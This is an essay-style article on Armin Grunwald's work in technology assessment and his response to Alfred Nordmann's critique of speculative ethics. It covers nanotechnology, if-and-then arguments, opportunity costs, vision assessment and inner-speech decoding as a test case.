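# Armin Grunwald's critique of speculative ethics for new and emerging technologies

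## Armin Grunwald, technology assessment and the nanotechnology debate

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who advises the German parliament on the consequences of new technologies. He is also part of a dispute among philosophers of technology about "speculative ethics", the critics' name for moral debate that treats technologies that may never exist as if they were on their way. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann opened the dispute in 2007 with an attack on the ethics of nanotechnology. Grunwald accepted part of that attack. He holds that reflection on far-off technologies can clarify concepts and show what is at stake, but cannot guide particular decisions.

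This view owes a good deal to his work in technology assessment. Grunwald, born in 1960, took his doctorate in theoretical physics and had no interest in technology at the time. In Grunwald and Frigo (2026), *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?*, a long interview with his colleague Giovanni Frigo, he describes the shock of going from quantum physics to a job writing software for luggage handling at a new airport. He began to study philosophy alongside the job as a counterweight. Then, in 1990, his local newspaper reported that the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, had founded an office for technology assessment. He was 30 and had not come across the term before. He thought that physics, software and philosophy together might qualify him for the field, and he found his first post in it at the German Aerospace Center.

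Grunwald has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, the largest institute of its kind in Germany, since October 1999. He has also headed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 2002 and held the chair of philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology since 2007. He is due to retire in 2027. He joined the German Ethics Council in 2021, and his term expired on 13 February 2025 (German Ethics Council, 2025). The council's profile of him also lists commissions on nuclear waste storage and automated driving, both subjects that required government decisions.

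### Technology assessment

Technology assessment (TA) is research that advises parliaments, the public and engineers on the possible consequences of technologies and the options for dealing with them. Grunwald (2026) recounts in *Science Advice to Parliaments* that TA began in the US Congress more than fifty years ago, when people were becoming more aware of the harm technology can do, and that many European parliaments have taken it up since the 1980s. No theory guided TA at the start, when researchers were trying to give legislators the help they wanted.

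Grunwald (2003) observed in *Technology assessment at the German Bundestag* that members of the Bundestag often cannot tell which premises expert knowledge rests on, and that they are fairly helpless when expert opinions conflict. TAB is designed to address this problem through a division of labour. ITAS has run the office since 1990 under a contract with the Bundestag. Parliament decides which questions TAB studies, and the contract guarantees the researchers scientific autonomy in answering them. For instance, TAB reported that in June 2026 the responsible committee approved a work programme for 2026/27 that includes artificial intelligence and draws on proposals from all parliamentary groups and the specialist committees.

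TAB gives parliament a set of alternatives and makes no categorical recommendations. In the interview with Frigo, Grunwald contrasts this with academies of science, which often tell politicians what to do in the belief that science knows best. He compares TAB's work to drawing maps of the future. The researchers sketch several paths and describe the costs and benefits of each, the conflicts it might provoke, its effects on sustainability and its possible military uses. Elected politicians then choose among the paths. Grunwald calls this role the "honest broker", a term he borrows from the American political scientist Roger Pielke. He bases it on TA's commitment to democracy, because an adviser who announces the one right answer takes a decision that belongs to parliament.

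An adviser who stays neutral may have no effect, yet the people who pay for TA expect it to make a difference. Grunwald concedes this tension but thinks an honest broker can still have influence. Choosing a subject for study draws attention to it, and TAB's study of a long power blackout had an impact before the office had published any results. Adding an option also changes the debate, particularly where an interested party has been insisting that there is no alternative. The researchers attach arguments to each option, so the options do not look equally good by the end. All this presupposes that arguments influence politics, as interests and lobbying do. Grunwald knows that some people find this assumption too idealistic, and he defends it as a conviction.

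This account matters to the later dispute over speculation mainly because it requires so much knowledge. A map of costs, conflicts and side effects is only as good as what is known about them.

### Ethics without facts, facts without norms

In the 1990s, German philosophers and social scientists argued over who should advise on technology. The philosophers offered ethics, and the social scientists offered technology assessment, which then rested mainly on sociological and economic research. Each camp often denied that the other had any competence. Grunwald (1999), in *Technology Assessment or Ethics of Technology?*, examined both sides' criticisms and concluded that each side was partly right.

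The charge against ethics was an "operational deficit". Philosophers could discuss moral principles at length, but they knew too little about technologies, how engineers and firms develop them, and the decisions politicians face, so their work was of little use in drafting laws. The philosophers accused TA of a "normative deficit". Its researchers understood technology well and could describe what a new power plant or drug might do, but they had no justified standard for calling one outcome better than another. Many of them held that value judgements were merely subjective and so could not be justified.

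Grunwald added that TA could not avoid value judgements by sticking to description. TAB's statutes forbade it to prescribe, but its researchers still had to choose their terms, and terms carry evaluations. The choice between "embryo" and "cell material", for example, settles part of the moral question before any argument begins. It is therefore better to state the values and give reasons for them. This qualifies the picture of the honest broker, because the options TAB presents are not free of values even when it leaves the choice to parliament.

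Grunwald concluded that TA and ethics complement each other and that their relative weight depends on the case. Where a technology raises no moral conflict, TA needs only something like a cost-benefit analysis, and ethics isn't needed. Where people disagree about what is right, advice has to be both informed and normative. In the interview with Frigo, he says that cooperation has mostly replaced the quarrel between the two fields and that hardly anyone in TA now denies that it deals with norms. He also limits what ethicists may claim in practical matters, where he considers ethics "conditionally-normative". Ethicists can show what follows for a decision if one accepts certain norms, but they leave the choice of whether to accept those norms to democratic debate.

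The 1999 argument assumes that ethics can bring reasons to the partnership and that TA can bring knowledge of consequences. It does not cover cases where nobody has that knowledge, and nanotechnology was becoming such a case at about this time.

### How nanotechnology set the problem

Nanotechnology is the deliberate manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Grunwald recounts its history in *Этика для нанотехнологии* ("Ethics for Nanotechnology"), an article published in Russian in 2015. The founding idea goes back to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. It began to look feasible in the 1980s, when a new kind of microscope allowed researchers to move single atoms across a surface. In the best-known demonstration, researchers wrote the name IBM with 35 atoms.

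The ideas that made the field famous went far beyond this. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described a "molecular assembler", a machine that would copy itself and build new materials by rearranging the atoms of whatever material was available. Drexler expected it to solve practically all of humanity's problems. Many scientists doubted that anyone could build one. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to handle individual atoms, since the fingers would also be made of atoms and would react with whatever they picked up. Grunwald nevertheless credits the vision with an important part in winning political support for nanotechnology, above all in the United States, where the Clinton administration's National Nanotechnology Initiative adopted the slogan "Shaping the World Atom by Atom".

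The same vision could also frighten people. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that self-replicating machines could escape human control, and he proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. Joy did not dispute the optimists' claim that an assembler was possible. As Grunwald puts it, he turned their picture of the future into a horror film. Neither side could point to an actual device. The nanotechnology that people could buy consisted of skin creams, car tyres and specially treated surfaces, which gave little reason to create a new branch of ethics. According to Grunwald, ethicists were responding to the hopes and fears rather than to these products.

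Three bioethicists, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (the Canadian physician, not the Australian philosopher), made the call for ethics explicit in 2003. Their article "Mind the gap" warned that the study of nanotechnology's ethical, environmental, legal and social implications was lagging behind the science. They thought that if nobody closed the gap, nanotechnology might go wrong and its benefits might be lost. The spending figures in Grunwald's article are consistent with their complaint. In 2001 the US initiative had set aside between 16 and 28 million dollars for research on social consequences, but only about half of that sum was used.

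Grunwald thought the call for more ethics was reasonable as policy, because people can deal with a moral problem more easily and better if they spot it early. But he saw that it contained no criterion for recognising an ethical problem in a technology that barely existed. Ordinary risk assessment was not possible either. From 2003 the public debate moved from assemblers to the more practical question of whether nanoparticles harm health and the environment, but even there the data needed for a classical risk assessment were missing.

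This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an example. Engineers introduced them around 1930 because they are neither flammable nor toxic. A ban then would have cost little, but nobody had a reason to ask for one. In 1974 two chemists worked out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. By then whole industries depended on them, and governments did not agree on a treaty to limit them until 1987.

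More careful design would not remove the dilemma, if Grunwald is right about where consequences come from. Good values built into a product do not fix what happens to it later, he told Frigo, because people put technologies to uses that no designer had in mind. To expect otherwise is in his view a remnant of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Some of the missing knowledge does not exist yet, since it depends on choices that people have still to make. (Grunwald later argued that early reflection is worth having even so, for a purpose other than steering the technology.)

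An office like TAB could not wait for the later stage. A team of its researchers produced a study of nanotechnology, published as a book in 2004, when governments were already spending heavily on the field. Legislators had to decide on research funding and safety rules when the available material consisted of laboratory results, a few consumer products and stories about assemblers.

### Was there a need for "nano-ethics"?

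Some philosophers concluded that such an unusual technology needed its own ethics. Grunwald examined this proposal in a 2005 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, looking for ethical questions in the field that were really new, and found hardly any. Nanotechnology mostly shifted the emphasis among questions that ethicists already knew and made some of them more pressing. In his Russian article, he names fields where people had long discussed these questions, including medical ethics, the ethics of technology and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Even the two most novel prospects, artificial life and electronic links between nervous systems and machines, had a philosophical tradition behind them.

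In 2005, Grunwald acknowledged two structural features of nanotechnology ethics as new. Lines of ethical thought that had been separate now met in one field, and visions of the future played an unusually large part in the public debate. He did not think either feature justified a new discipline, and he called the proposal for an independent "nano-ethics" exaggerated.

Grunwald later softened this position somewhat. At the end of the Russian article, he recommends a special sub-discipline within applied ethics, arguing that this would be more productive than scattering the questions among the existing branches. The change is probably smaller than it looks, since a sub-discipline is less than the independent field he had rejected. The English summary still reports hardly any completely new ethical aspects, and the article's most recent reference dates from 2008. Grunwald also writes in the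 article that the name of the debate matters little as long as the debate takes place.

Grunwald's interest in the visions stayed constant. Ethicists of nanotechnology often deal with products that do not exist, and nobody knows when or in what form they will appear. Grunwald thinks this work still has a point, because talk about such products already influences research funding and public debate, and because research programmes often follow the visions and so produce real technology, though not always what was promised. This is a reason to study the visions, but not necessarily a reason to make moral judgements about the imagined products, and ethicists in the early 2000s did not always separate the two. Their field was growing quickly, with conferences, summer schools and research funding. In 2007 it gained a journal, *NanoEthics*, whose first volume included Nordmann's attack.

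## Alfred Nordmann's case against speculative ethics, and the replies

Alfred Nordmann is a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt who describes himself as a reluctant ethicist. In 2004 he drafted a European report on "converging technologies", the expected merging of nanotechnology with biology, computing and brain research. Some American promoters of this merger hoped it would free people from the limits of their bodies and minds, and ethicists were already arguing over whether that would be good. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both sides for debating the technology as though it were already coming.

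Nordmann criticized debates about indefinite life extension, direct links between minds and machines, and new senses, all of which presuppose scientific breakthroughs that had not happened. His criticism did not cover enhancements that people can already buy, such as glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra, which raise ethical questions that people can discuss without a forecast.

### The if-and-then argument

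An if-and-then argument starts from a technology that is merely possible and ends with a consequence that supposedly demands attention now. Between the "if" and the "then", the speaker stops treating the technology as hypothetical. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. If we could end ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. He accepts this conditional as true and legitimate, and accepting it requires no view about biology. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is complicit in murder.

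In the second statement, the treatment has become a research programme that may fail, the question has become a verdict, and the person accused is someone who doubts a forecast rather than someone who keeps a working therapy from a dying person. None of this follows from the original conditional, which doesn't oblige us to consider the question until someone shows that the "if" holds. Nordmann wrote the foreshortened version himself, as an illustration. He quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, but that remark alone is not an accusation against doubters.

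An advocate of the research could repair the argument by restoring the "if" as a probability. The argument would then be that the research has some chance of success, success would save many lives, and so the research deserves some support. This is a respectable argument, but it requires estimating that chance and comparing the research with other ways of saving lives, which the foreshortened version does not do.

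Nordmann contrasts the conditional about ageing with one about climate: if present warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. Whatever one thinks of the timescale, people responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, not by designing an ethics for life in a flooded country. Both questions are about the past and present, and evidence can help answer them. The matching question about ageing would be what today's biology gives us reason to expect.

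The contrast is slightly too simple, because a country that builds dykes has to plan for seas that may never rise as far as feared. Still, its planners extrapolate from a measured trend, and their forecast could come true without a scientific breakthrough.

### The argument from credulity

One of Nordmann's three arguments against speculative ethics is that foresight should be taken seriously only if the people offering it have checked whether the technology is feasible. He says that forecasters of human enhancement have not done this, and that they use rhetorical moves to make the check look unnecessary. He concludes that we should not take their forecasts seriously.

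Nordmann spends much of the paper documenting the second premise. A journalist at *The Guardian* assured readers that a future of routine brain implants was not far-fetched, arguing that it was the most conservative of the scenarios in circulation. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan presented enhancement as a continuation of agriculture and plumbing. Nordmann replies that plumbing makes the world easier to manage for creatures with limits and was never an attempt to remove those limits. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that a bias towards the status quo may explain much of the opposition to enhancement. Nordmann thinks this reverses the burden of proof, because sceptics must now justify refusing to prepare for something that nobody has shown to be possible. He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's remark that any picture of 2050 without human-level machine intelligence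 rests on a big assumption. Nordmann called that prospect "incredible", a judgement that looks much less plausible today.

Nordmann's best example comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. With only two data points, the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. If patients gained the same number of bits every year, they would reach about 170 bits, or 22 letters, a minute by 2020. If their speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would pass a million bits a minute. Nordmann thinks Moore's Law, the computer industry's rule of exponential growth, made the choice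 of curve look natural.

This argument is effective against badly supported forecasts. It leaves open whether someone could support a forecast of a remote technology well.

### Scarce attention, and Roache's reply

The argument from scarcity is that ethicists have limited time, and the hours they spend on a technology that may never exist leave fewer for one that is already changing people's lives. If the existing technology needs their attention more, they have wasted those hours. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being gullible.

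In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache addressed this argument and largely left the other two aside. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and have to give up some of the most important projects in ethics. She considers the issue of speculation a distraction. In her view, ethicists and scientists should work on whatever does most for the things we value, which can include work on an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

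Roache's rule is closer to Nordmann's position than it looks. Anyone who follows it still has to compare the good of thinking about a remote technology with the good of thinking about a current one. Roache and Nordmann therefore both accept that attention is scarce, but they differ over how the comparison turns out. They disagree more deeply about whether ethicists can guide science by considering consequences that nobody yet knows. Roache's case depends on this, but even Grunwald, who does not oppose speculation, doubts it.

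Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, objected that Roache had mistaken Nordmann's target. Roache defends speculation in general, but Nordmann attacks a particular kind of ethical analysis applied to speculative futures. On Schick's reading, Nordmann worries less about wasted attention than about ethical debate making an imagined technology seem real. Nordmann later gave a similar answer in a discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Roache had counted thought experiments as speculative ethics, and he replied that people who conduct them know the premise is counterfactual and are not preparing for its impacts.

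Schick's defence fits most of Nordmann's 2007 paper, but the complaint that Roache attacked does appear there. In the abstract, Nordmann accuses speculative ethicists of squandering a scarce resource, and within two years he had made this his main charge.

### Are the questions intelligible?

Nordmann's most ambitious argument takes up much of the second half of his paper. If technology will change human beings, an ethicist who wants to judge the result needs a standard. A fixed human nature would provide one, but history is evidence against it and opponents can dismiss it as metaphysics. She could use present values, but the premise is that people in the future will no longer hold them. Insisting on them would be paternalism towards the people who will live with the technology. If she rejects all paternalism, she has to stop doing ethics and let the future take its course.

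Nordmann adds that we cannot, strictly speaking, imagine ourselves as other than we are. His reasoning is roughly that a human being is a more or less integrated whole of body, mind, history and purposes. To call a change an improvement of that whole, or of the species, we would need a vantage point from which to compare the versions, and we have none. He wonders, for example, whether humanity would be better off with many more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them might start beating one another up. Wishing to play the piano like Glenn Gould does make sense, because we know how to pursue it through education and practice. Someone who wants a technical route instead has to treat the person as a set of functions, such as strength and intelligence, and increase them one at a time. The familiar dispute between those who weigh consequences and those who defend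 human integrity starts only after this step, when both sides are discussing a technical system and have lost sight of the human being.

This argument seems to prove too much. People can sensibly ask whether they would like to live twenty years longer without having a theory of the whole person. Nordmann himself recommends asking whether you would choose your own body and mind if you were free to choose. The argument also covers only technologies that change people. Drexler's molecular assembler may be impossible, but an economy in which goods cost almost nothing is intelligible.

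In his later discussion paper, Nordmann restated the point in a more defensible form. He argued that although we can judge an imagined world as a place for people like us, we cannot anticipate how people would judge it after a new technology had changed their values, because we would need to know how society will develop in the meantime. On this version, the questions are meaningful, but we lack the knowledge to answer them.

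### What ethicists should study instead

Nordmann still sees a use for imagined scenarios. Philosophers take Descartes's story of a demon who deceives us about everything we perceive seriously enough to learn from it without believing it, and stories about immortality can serve the same purpose. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, makes a compatible distinction between moral theory and applied ethics. Extreme examples have a place in moral theory so far as its principles are meant to hold in extreme circumstances (an assumption that itself needs an argument), but they are harder to justify in applied ethics.

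In assessing real research, Nordmann would ask why we should accept a particular promise now, rather than what the future will bring. He would ask whether the promise is credible, whether the technology solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what the vision implies is wrong with us as we are. He calls this vision assessment and cites Grunwald for the term. For instance, if biomedical researchers describe human cells as factories with machinery that breaks and can be repaired, an ethicist can examine how that picture affects our idea of a person. She needn't guess whether the repairs will ever work, because the picture already guides funded research.

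The American political scientist David Guston objected that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann replied that people are freer when they treat scenarios as proposals they can accept or reject than when they brace for something that is supposedly coming.

Nordmann also wanted ethicists to look at powerful technologies that already exist. His main example is deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve tremors or severe depression when the current is switched on, but also affect mood. He describes the procedure, rather drastically, as a set of very small lobotomies, and thinks it raises the prospect of people under remote control, even if the patients hold the control themselves. He also mentions networks of radio tags that track objects and people, and new materials, since few twentieth-century technologies had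 larger consequences than plastics.

### Nordmann and Rip on opportunity costs

Nordmann stated the scarcity argument in full in a commentary with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology policy. Its title, *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), recalls the 2003 warning that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports since that warning, but found that a new gap had opened. They argued that most of the work was too futuristic and that ethicists were neglecting gradual developments that mattered more.

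They explained this by arguing that public concern had created a demand for nanotechnology ethics. The most visionary promoters were the first to call for it, because a moral debate about a product makes the claim that the product is coming more credible. Ethicists also like hard cases, and they found them in the promoters' visions.

In a 2007 collection on nanoethics, the editors defended attention to remote scenarios. They wrote that advanced nanotechnology might be a distant possibility but would be so disruptive that it merited consideration, and that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this comparison omits the opportunity cost, meaning what else ethicists could have done with the same resources.

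A little notation, which is not theirs, makes the dispute clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the technology arrives, *L* the harm if it finds us unprepared, and *r* the share of that harm which reflection today would prevent. Early reflection is then worth *p* × *r* × *L*. The editors compare this with the cost of a false alarm, which is small. Nordmann and Rip compare it with *V*, the good that the same people would do by working on something else, so early reflection pays only if

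*p* × *r* × *L* > *V*.

They are right about the form of the comparison, but the inequality does not establish which side is larger. A large enough *L* can outweigh a tiny *p*, as longtermists argue. The factor *r* is easy to forget, but even a probable and terrible technology gives ethicists no reason to start today if nothing they could work out today would help.

Nordmann and Rip rely on examples and estimate none of these quantities. Ethicists had taken a lively interest in thought-reading implants and their threat to privacy. Such scenarios leave out the brain's plasticity. The brain adapts to an implant, and other regions may take over the functions concerned. Nobody knew enough about the brain and implant together to predict how they would perform. Sensors were improving quickly, but mind reading would also need progress in linguistics and cognitive psychology, which move more slowly.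 Meanwhile, specialists in nanoethics mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could alter their moods and even their personalities.

That last claim is about one community and does not show that ethics as a whole had neglected the technology. In *Thinking Ahead on Deep Brain Stimulation*, Johansson, Garwicz and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that the ethicists who did study it were concentrating on current devices and ignoring the next generation, which might raise quite different concerns.

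Other evidence for crowding out is also mixed. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, side with Nordmann and treat moral reflection as a scarce good that ethicists ought to distribute justly, with priority for people who suffer now from famine, exploitation or poor health care. They point to stem-cell research, where the dispute over the moral status of embryos drew attention away from informed consent and the exploitation of women. This suggests that attention is limited, but it isn't evidence against speculation, because researchers were destroying actual embryos. Their account of genomic medicine somewhat weakens their conclusion. In 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined doctors in 2010 prescribing preventive drugs based on genetic tests, and the date proved far too early. Yet King and colleagues credit the ethical work of those years, which received five per cent of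 the Human Genome Project's budget, with helping to produce appropriate guidelines and legislation.

Nordmann and Rip propose two remedies. First, ethicists should encourage discussion of the quality of promises, because few institutions check the claims people make for nanotechnology or hold anyone to account for them. A good start would be to examine how scientists, journalists and university press offices represent the field. Second, ethicists should speak of nanotechnologies in the plural. Antibacterial surfaces raise different questions from smaller computer chips or new methods of drug design, and talk of a coming industrial revolution obscures these differences.

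After meeting Nordmann at a workshop near Edinburgh, the physicist Richard Jones reported in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann wanted a committee of historians and statisticians to assess claims of exponential technological growth, and an academy of science to determine whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. Checking promises in this way requires deciding which scenarios are more plausible. That is in tension with Nordmann's 2007 paper, where he held that ethicists need not make such decisions.

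Diane Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, answered the plea for less speculation with three uses for it, drawing on the history of environmental ethics and looking mainly at computing. Speculation can bring out important values that people would otherwise neglect, show new ways to frame an issue, and prompt questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. None of these benefits requires the scenario to come true, so Michelfelder is not defending if-and-then arguments. The third use poses a problem for the opportunity-cost argument, because ethicists can prioritize only issues that someone has already noticed, and speculation is one way of noticing them. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, add that funders and universities that judge all bioethics by its practical impact may restrict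 speculative work without good reason.

### Mind reading as a test case

In 2007, Nordmann included mind reading by machine in his list of if-and-then arguments. According to this argument, if engineers could connect machines directly to brains, their research would threaten the privacy of thought. Data-protection experts in Germany had already held a conference on the subject. Nordmann denied that any existing trend led to mind reading. A patient who controls a device by concentrating is not transmitting a thought. Thoughts have meaning, and on some theories meaning exists among people who share a language rather than inside a single brain. In his later discussion paper, he still held that the capability was neither in the making nor emerging.

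In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or the nerve disease ALS. Electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, recorded their brain activity while they imagined speaking. Three of them used a system that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two participants, it got between 26 and 54 per cent wrong.

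The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers rose as the trial went on, apparently because the participants were counting silently. When participants had more open-ended thoughts, such as recalling a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase.

So Nordmann was wrong that nothing of the kind was emerging, at least by the time of the laboratory work that followed his later paper. Machines can now detect some of the words that people say silently to themselves, occasionally without the speaker intending it. His point about meaning holds up better. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, a 2026 review, defines inner speech as thinking in pure meanings and distinguishes it from imagined articulation and from silent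 repetition as a memory aid. The signals that electrodes detected in motor cortex look more like the latter two. But a machine that detects a silent sentence can threaten privacy even without decoding pure meanings.

For people without implants, the danger is more remote. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, another 2026 paper, describes a study that used magnetic recordings from outside the head to distinguish five imagined phrases, such as "I need help". The results were well above chance, but the equipment is expensive and cumbersome, and identifying one phrase out of five is far from mind reading. The workshop's forecast also did not come true by its date. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues still described communication at the speed of normal speech as something inner-speech devices might make possible.

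The case fits the opportunity-cost argument better than it fits Nordmann's view of the science. Kunz and colleagues took up the privacy problem when they had four volunteers and no product on the market. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data, and built another that stays locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In tests with one participant, the second system handled the keyword correctly 98.75 per cent of the time. They call these safeguards initial explorations. Still, they could design them around a signal they had measured, which nobody could have done in 2007. The older debate may have made researchers more alert to the danger, but it is hard to name a safeguard that came too late because ethicists had waited.

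## Grunwald's distinction between applied ethics and exploring possible futures

Grunwald answered Nordmann in a 2010 article in *NanoEthics* and developed his answer in a later book chapter. He thought if the critics were right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided, and ethicists would have to either radically reorient the field or refute the criticism. He sorted the criticism into four arguments and examined each. The critics repeatedly complain that ethics built on speculation is arbitrary and that ethicists neglect the nanotechnology that is actually on its way.

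Grunwald concluded that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that someone first examines the knowledge behind it. But he held that reflection on speculative consequences is never applied ethics, which is moral reasoning meant to guide particular decisions. He called such reflection explorative philosophy. It clarifies concepts, assumptions and stakes at an early stage, without judging the technology or prescribing action.

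An ethicist who advises for or against a product has to compare the world with it and the world without it. If she has no reliable knowledge of how the two would differ, she has nothing to apply her principles to, and better principles won't help. She can still ask what people mean by the product's name, what they hope for and what would be at stake if they were right. On this view, the critics were right that much of nanoethics could not guide decisions, but this didn't mean ethicists should stop working on it.

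Grunwald noted that his analysis resembled Roache's in some respects, but he thought he had gone further by insisting that statements about the future be examined. Roache wants ethicists to weigh how likely and how bad an outcome is, while Grunwald first asks where those estimates come from.

### Taking a future apart

Nobody can yet check a statement about 2060 against what happens that year, so Grunwald examines what went into the statement, all of which exists today. In *Technikzukünfte als Forschungsgegenstand der Geistes- und Sozialwissenschaften* ("Technology Futures as a Research Subject for the Humanities and Social Sciences"), he argues that people make technology futures rather than discover them. He includes market forecasts, energy scenarios, the visions of research managers and science fiction films. Their makers all work from what they now know, assume, value and think important.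 Because people differ in these respects, they produce many different futures. This is also true of computer simulations, because someone has to choose their inputs.

Two of the ingredients are easy to overlook. One is the assumption that everything else will carry on as usual, and the other is the set of assumptions that the makers adopt without grounding them in knowledge. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald*, a web page on his approach, quotes him on both. Separating the ingredients lets others test each one and compare the result with rival futures.

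Grunwald's procedure can be applied to the 2006 forecast, which Nordmann had criticised, that paralysed patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. The knowledge in the forecast was two measured transmission rates. The forecast also assumed that no biological limit would interfere and that the rate would keep growing as it had between the two measurements. Its choice of the speed of speech as the goal was a value judgement, though hardly a controversial one. The assumption about growth is the weak one, as Nordmann also saw. The procedure has the advantage that it works equally well on gloomy forecasts and that a well-supported forecast can pass.

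acatech's *Technology Futures*, a publication of the German academy of science and engineering, turns the idea into a rule for advisers. It holds that there are no objective technology futures, and that the people who produce them should disclose the values, agendas and interests behind them.

Grunwald concedes that disclosure can be difficult, because it is usually unclear how a future was put together from its ingredients, and complex models make this harder to follow. Careful work can also produce contradictory futures. A government can use futures that converge as a framework and look for the best decision within it. It can't do this with widely divergent futures, but Grunwald thinks it can still learn something from them about the people who made them.

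### Vision assessment and hermeneutic technology assessment

The nanotechnology debate led to two methods for this kind of learning, vision assessment and later hermeneutic technology assessment. Grunwald recalls in the interview with Frigo that assessors developed them because members of parliament in Britain and Germany wanted orientation when a classical risk assessment was not possible.

Vision assessment examines what a particular vision of a future technology contains, what it assumes and how it affects present debate. Hermeneutic technology assessment is broader. It uses hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to interpret the meanings that people give to a new technology, without predicting the technology's effects. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) distinguish a "future present", such as the actual state of medicine in 2060, from a "present future",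 such as the picture of medicine in 2060 that people hold today. Only the present future can be studied. *The Futures Circle*, a framework for such studies, also starts from the premise that these pictures are not predictions.

Grunwald proposes tracing a vision from the people who make it to those who use it. Philosophers would reconstruct how its content depends on its assumptions, and literary scholars would look for old stories that recur in it. Historians would compare it with the futures of earlier periods. Sociologists could study the rules and hierarchies of groups that build scenarios, much as they already do with laboratories. He admits that research had not begun to establish what makes a vision spread or take effect. This is a gap in his case, because he justifies the study of visions largely by their influence on funding and public debate.

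Grunwald's later book *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation* applies the approach to nanotechnology, synthetic biology, robots and the enhancement of animals and humans. He treats the human enhancement debate as a diagnosis of the present. For example, if people are excited about a pill that would let them work through the night, their excitement is evidence about their working lives, whether or not anyone ever makes the pill.

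Sand (2023), in *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA*, asks whether exploring possible futures fits the basic commitments of technology assessment. The question is reasonable because assessors are supposed to help people decide about technologies, and a committee could learn a great deal about its own hopes and still not know how to vote. Grunwald answers in the interview that exploration prepares for later assessment. Authorities can now carry out ordinary environmental assessments of nanoproducts, which was impossible twenty years ago. It is hard to say how much the earlier interpretive work contributed, because somebody had to measure what the particles do in any case.

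### Early, middle and late stages

Grunwald's division of labour also gives him an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can change a technology only before they know its effects. He wrote in 2010 that the dilemma was exaggerated. In the interview, he argues that if it held strictly, technology assessment would be impossible, yet people do it. He attributes the dilemma to a sharp division between "too early" and "too late". In practice, he says, assessors are always somewhere in between and should choose a method that suits the knowledge they have.

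| Stage | What people know | What assessors can do | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Little about products or effects | Clarify terms, novelty and stakes | Vision assessment, hermeneutic technology assessment |
| Middle | Likely fields of use and possible products | Advise on innovation strategies and policy | Scenarios |
| Late | Specific designs and plans | Bring foresight and ethics into the engineering | Constructive technology assessment, value-sensitive design, systems analysis |

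Constructive technology assessment and value-sensitive design both bring social expectations and ethical values into a product's design while engineers are still working on it.

Grunwald contrasts two examples. The first is the use of nanoparticles to make food last longer. Assessors can ask about regulation, consumer protection, labels, the commitments companies should make and the responsibility of individuals. These questions have recognizable answers. For example, a regulator could approve the particles, require a label, demand more tests or refuse permission, and assessors can give the reasons for each option. They may lack some of the data, as they did in the early 2000s, but they know which data are missing and roughly how to get them.

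The second example is early thinking about synthetic biology, the attempt to design living things or their parts to order, and about human enhancement. Grunwald expects such thinking to improve concepts. Ethicists can ask what is really new in synthetic biology and whether it assumes that a living thing is nothing more than its parts. They can also ask what "enhancement" means and how it relates to ideas of human nature. Suppose two people disagree about a future memory drug, and one regards restoring an old person's memory as healing while the other regards it as enhancement. Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether to permit the drug, but they could then see whether they disagree about anything besides the word.

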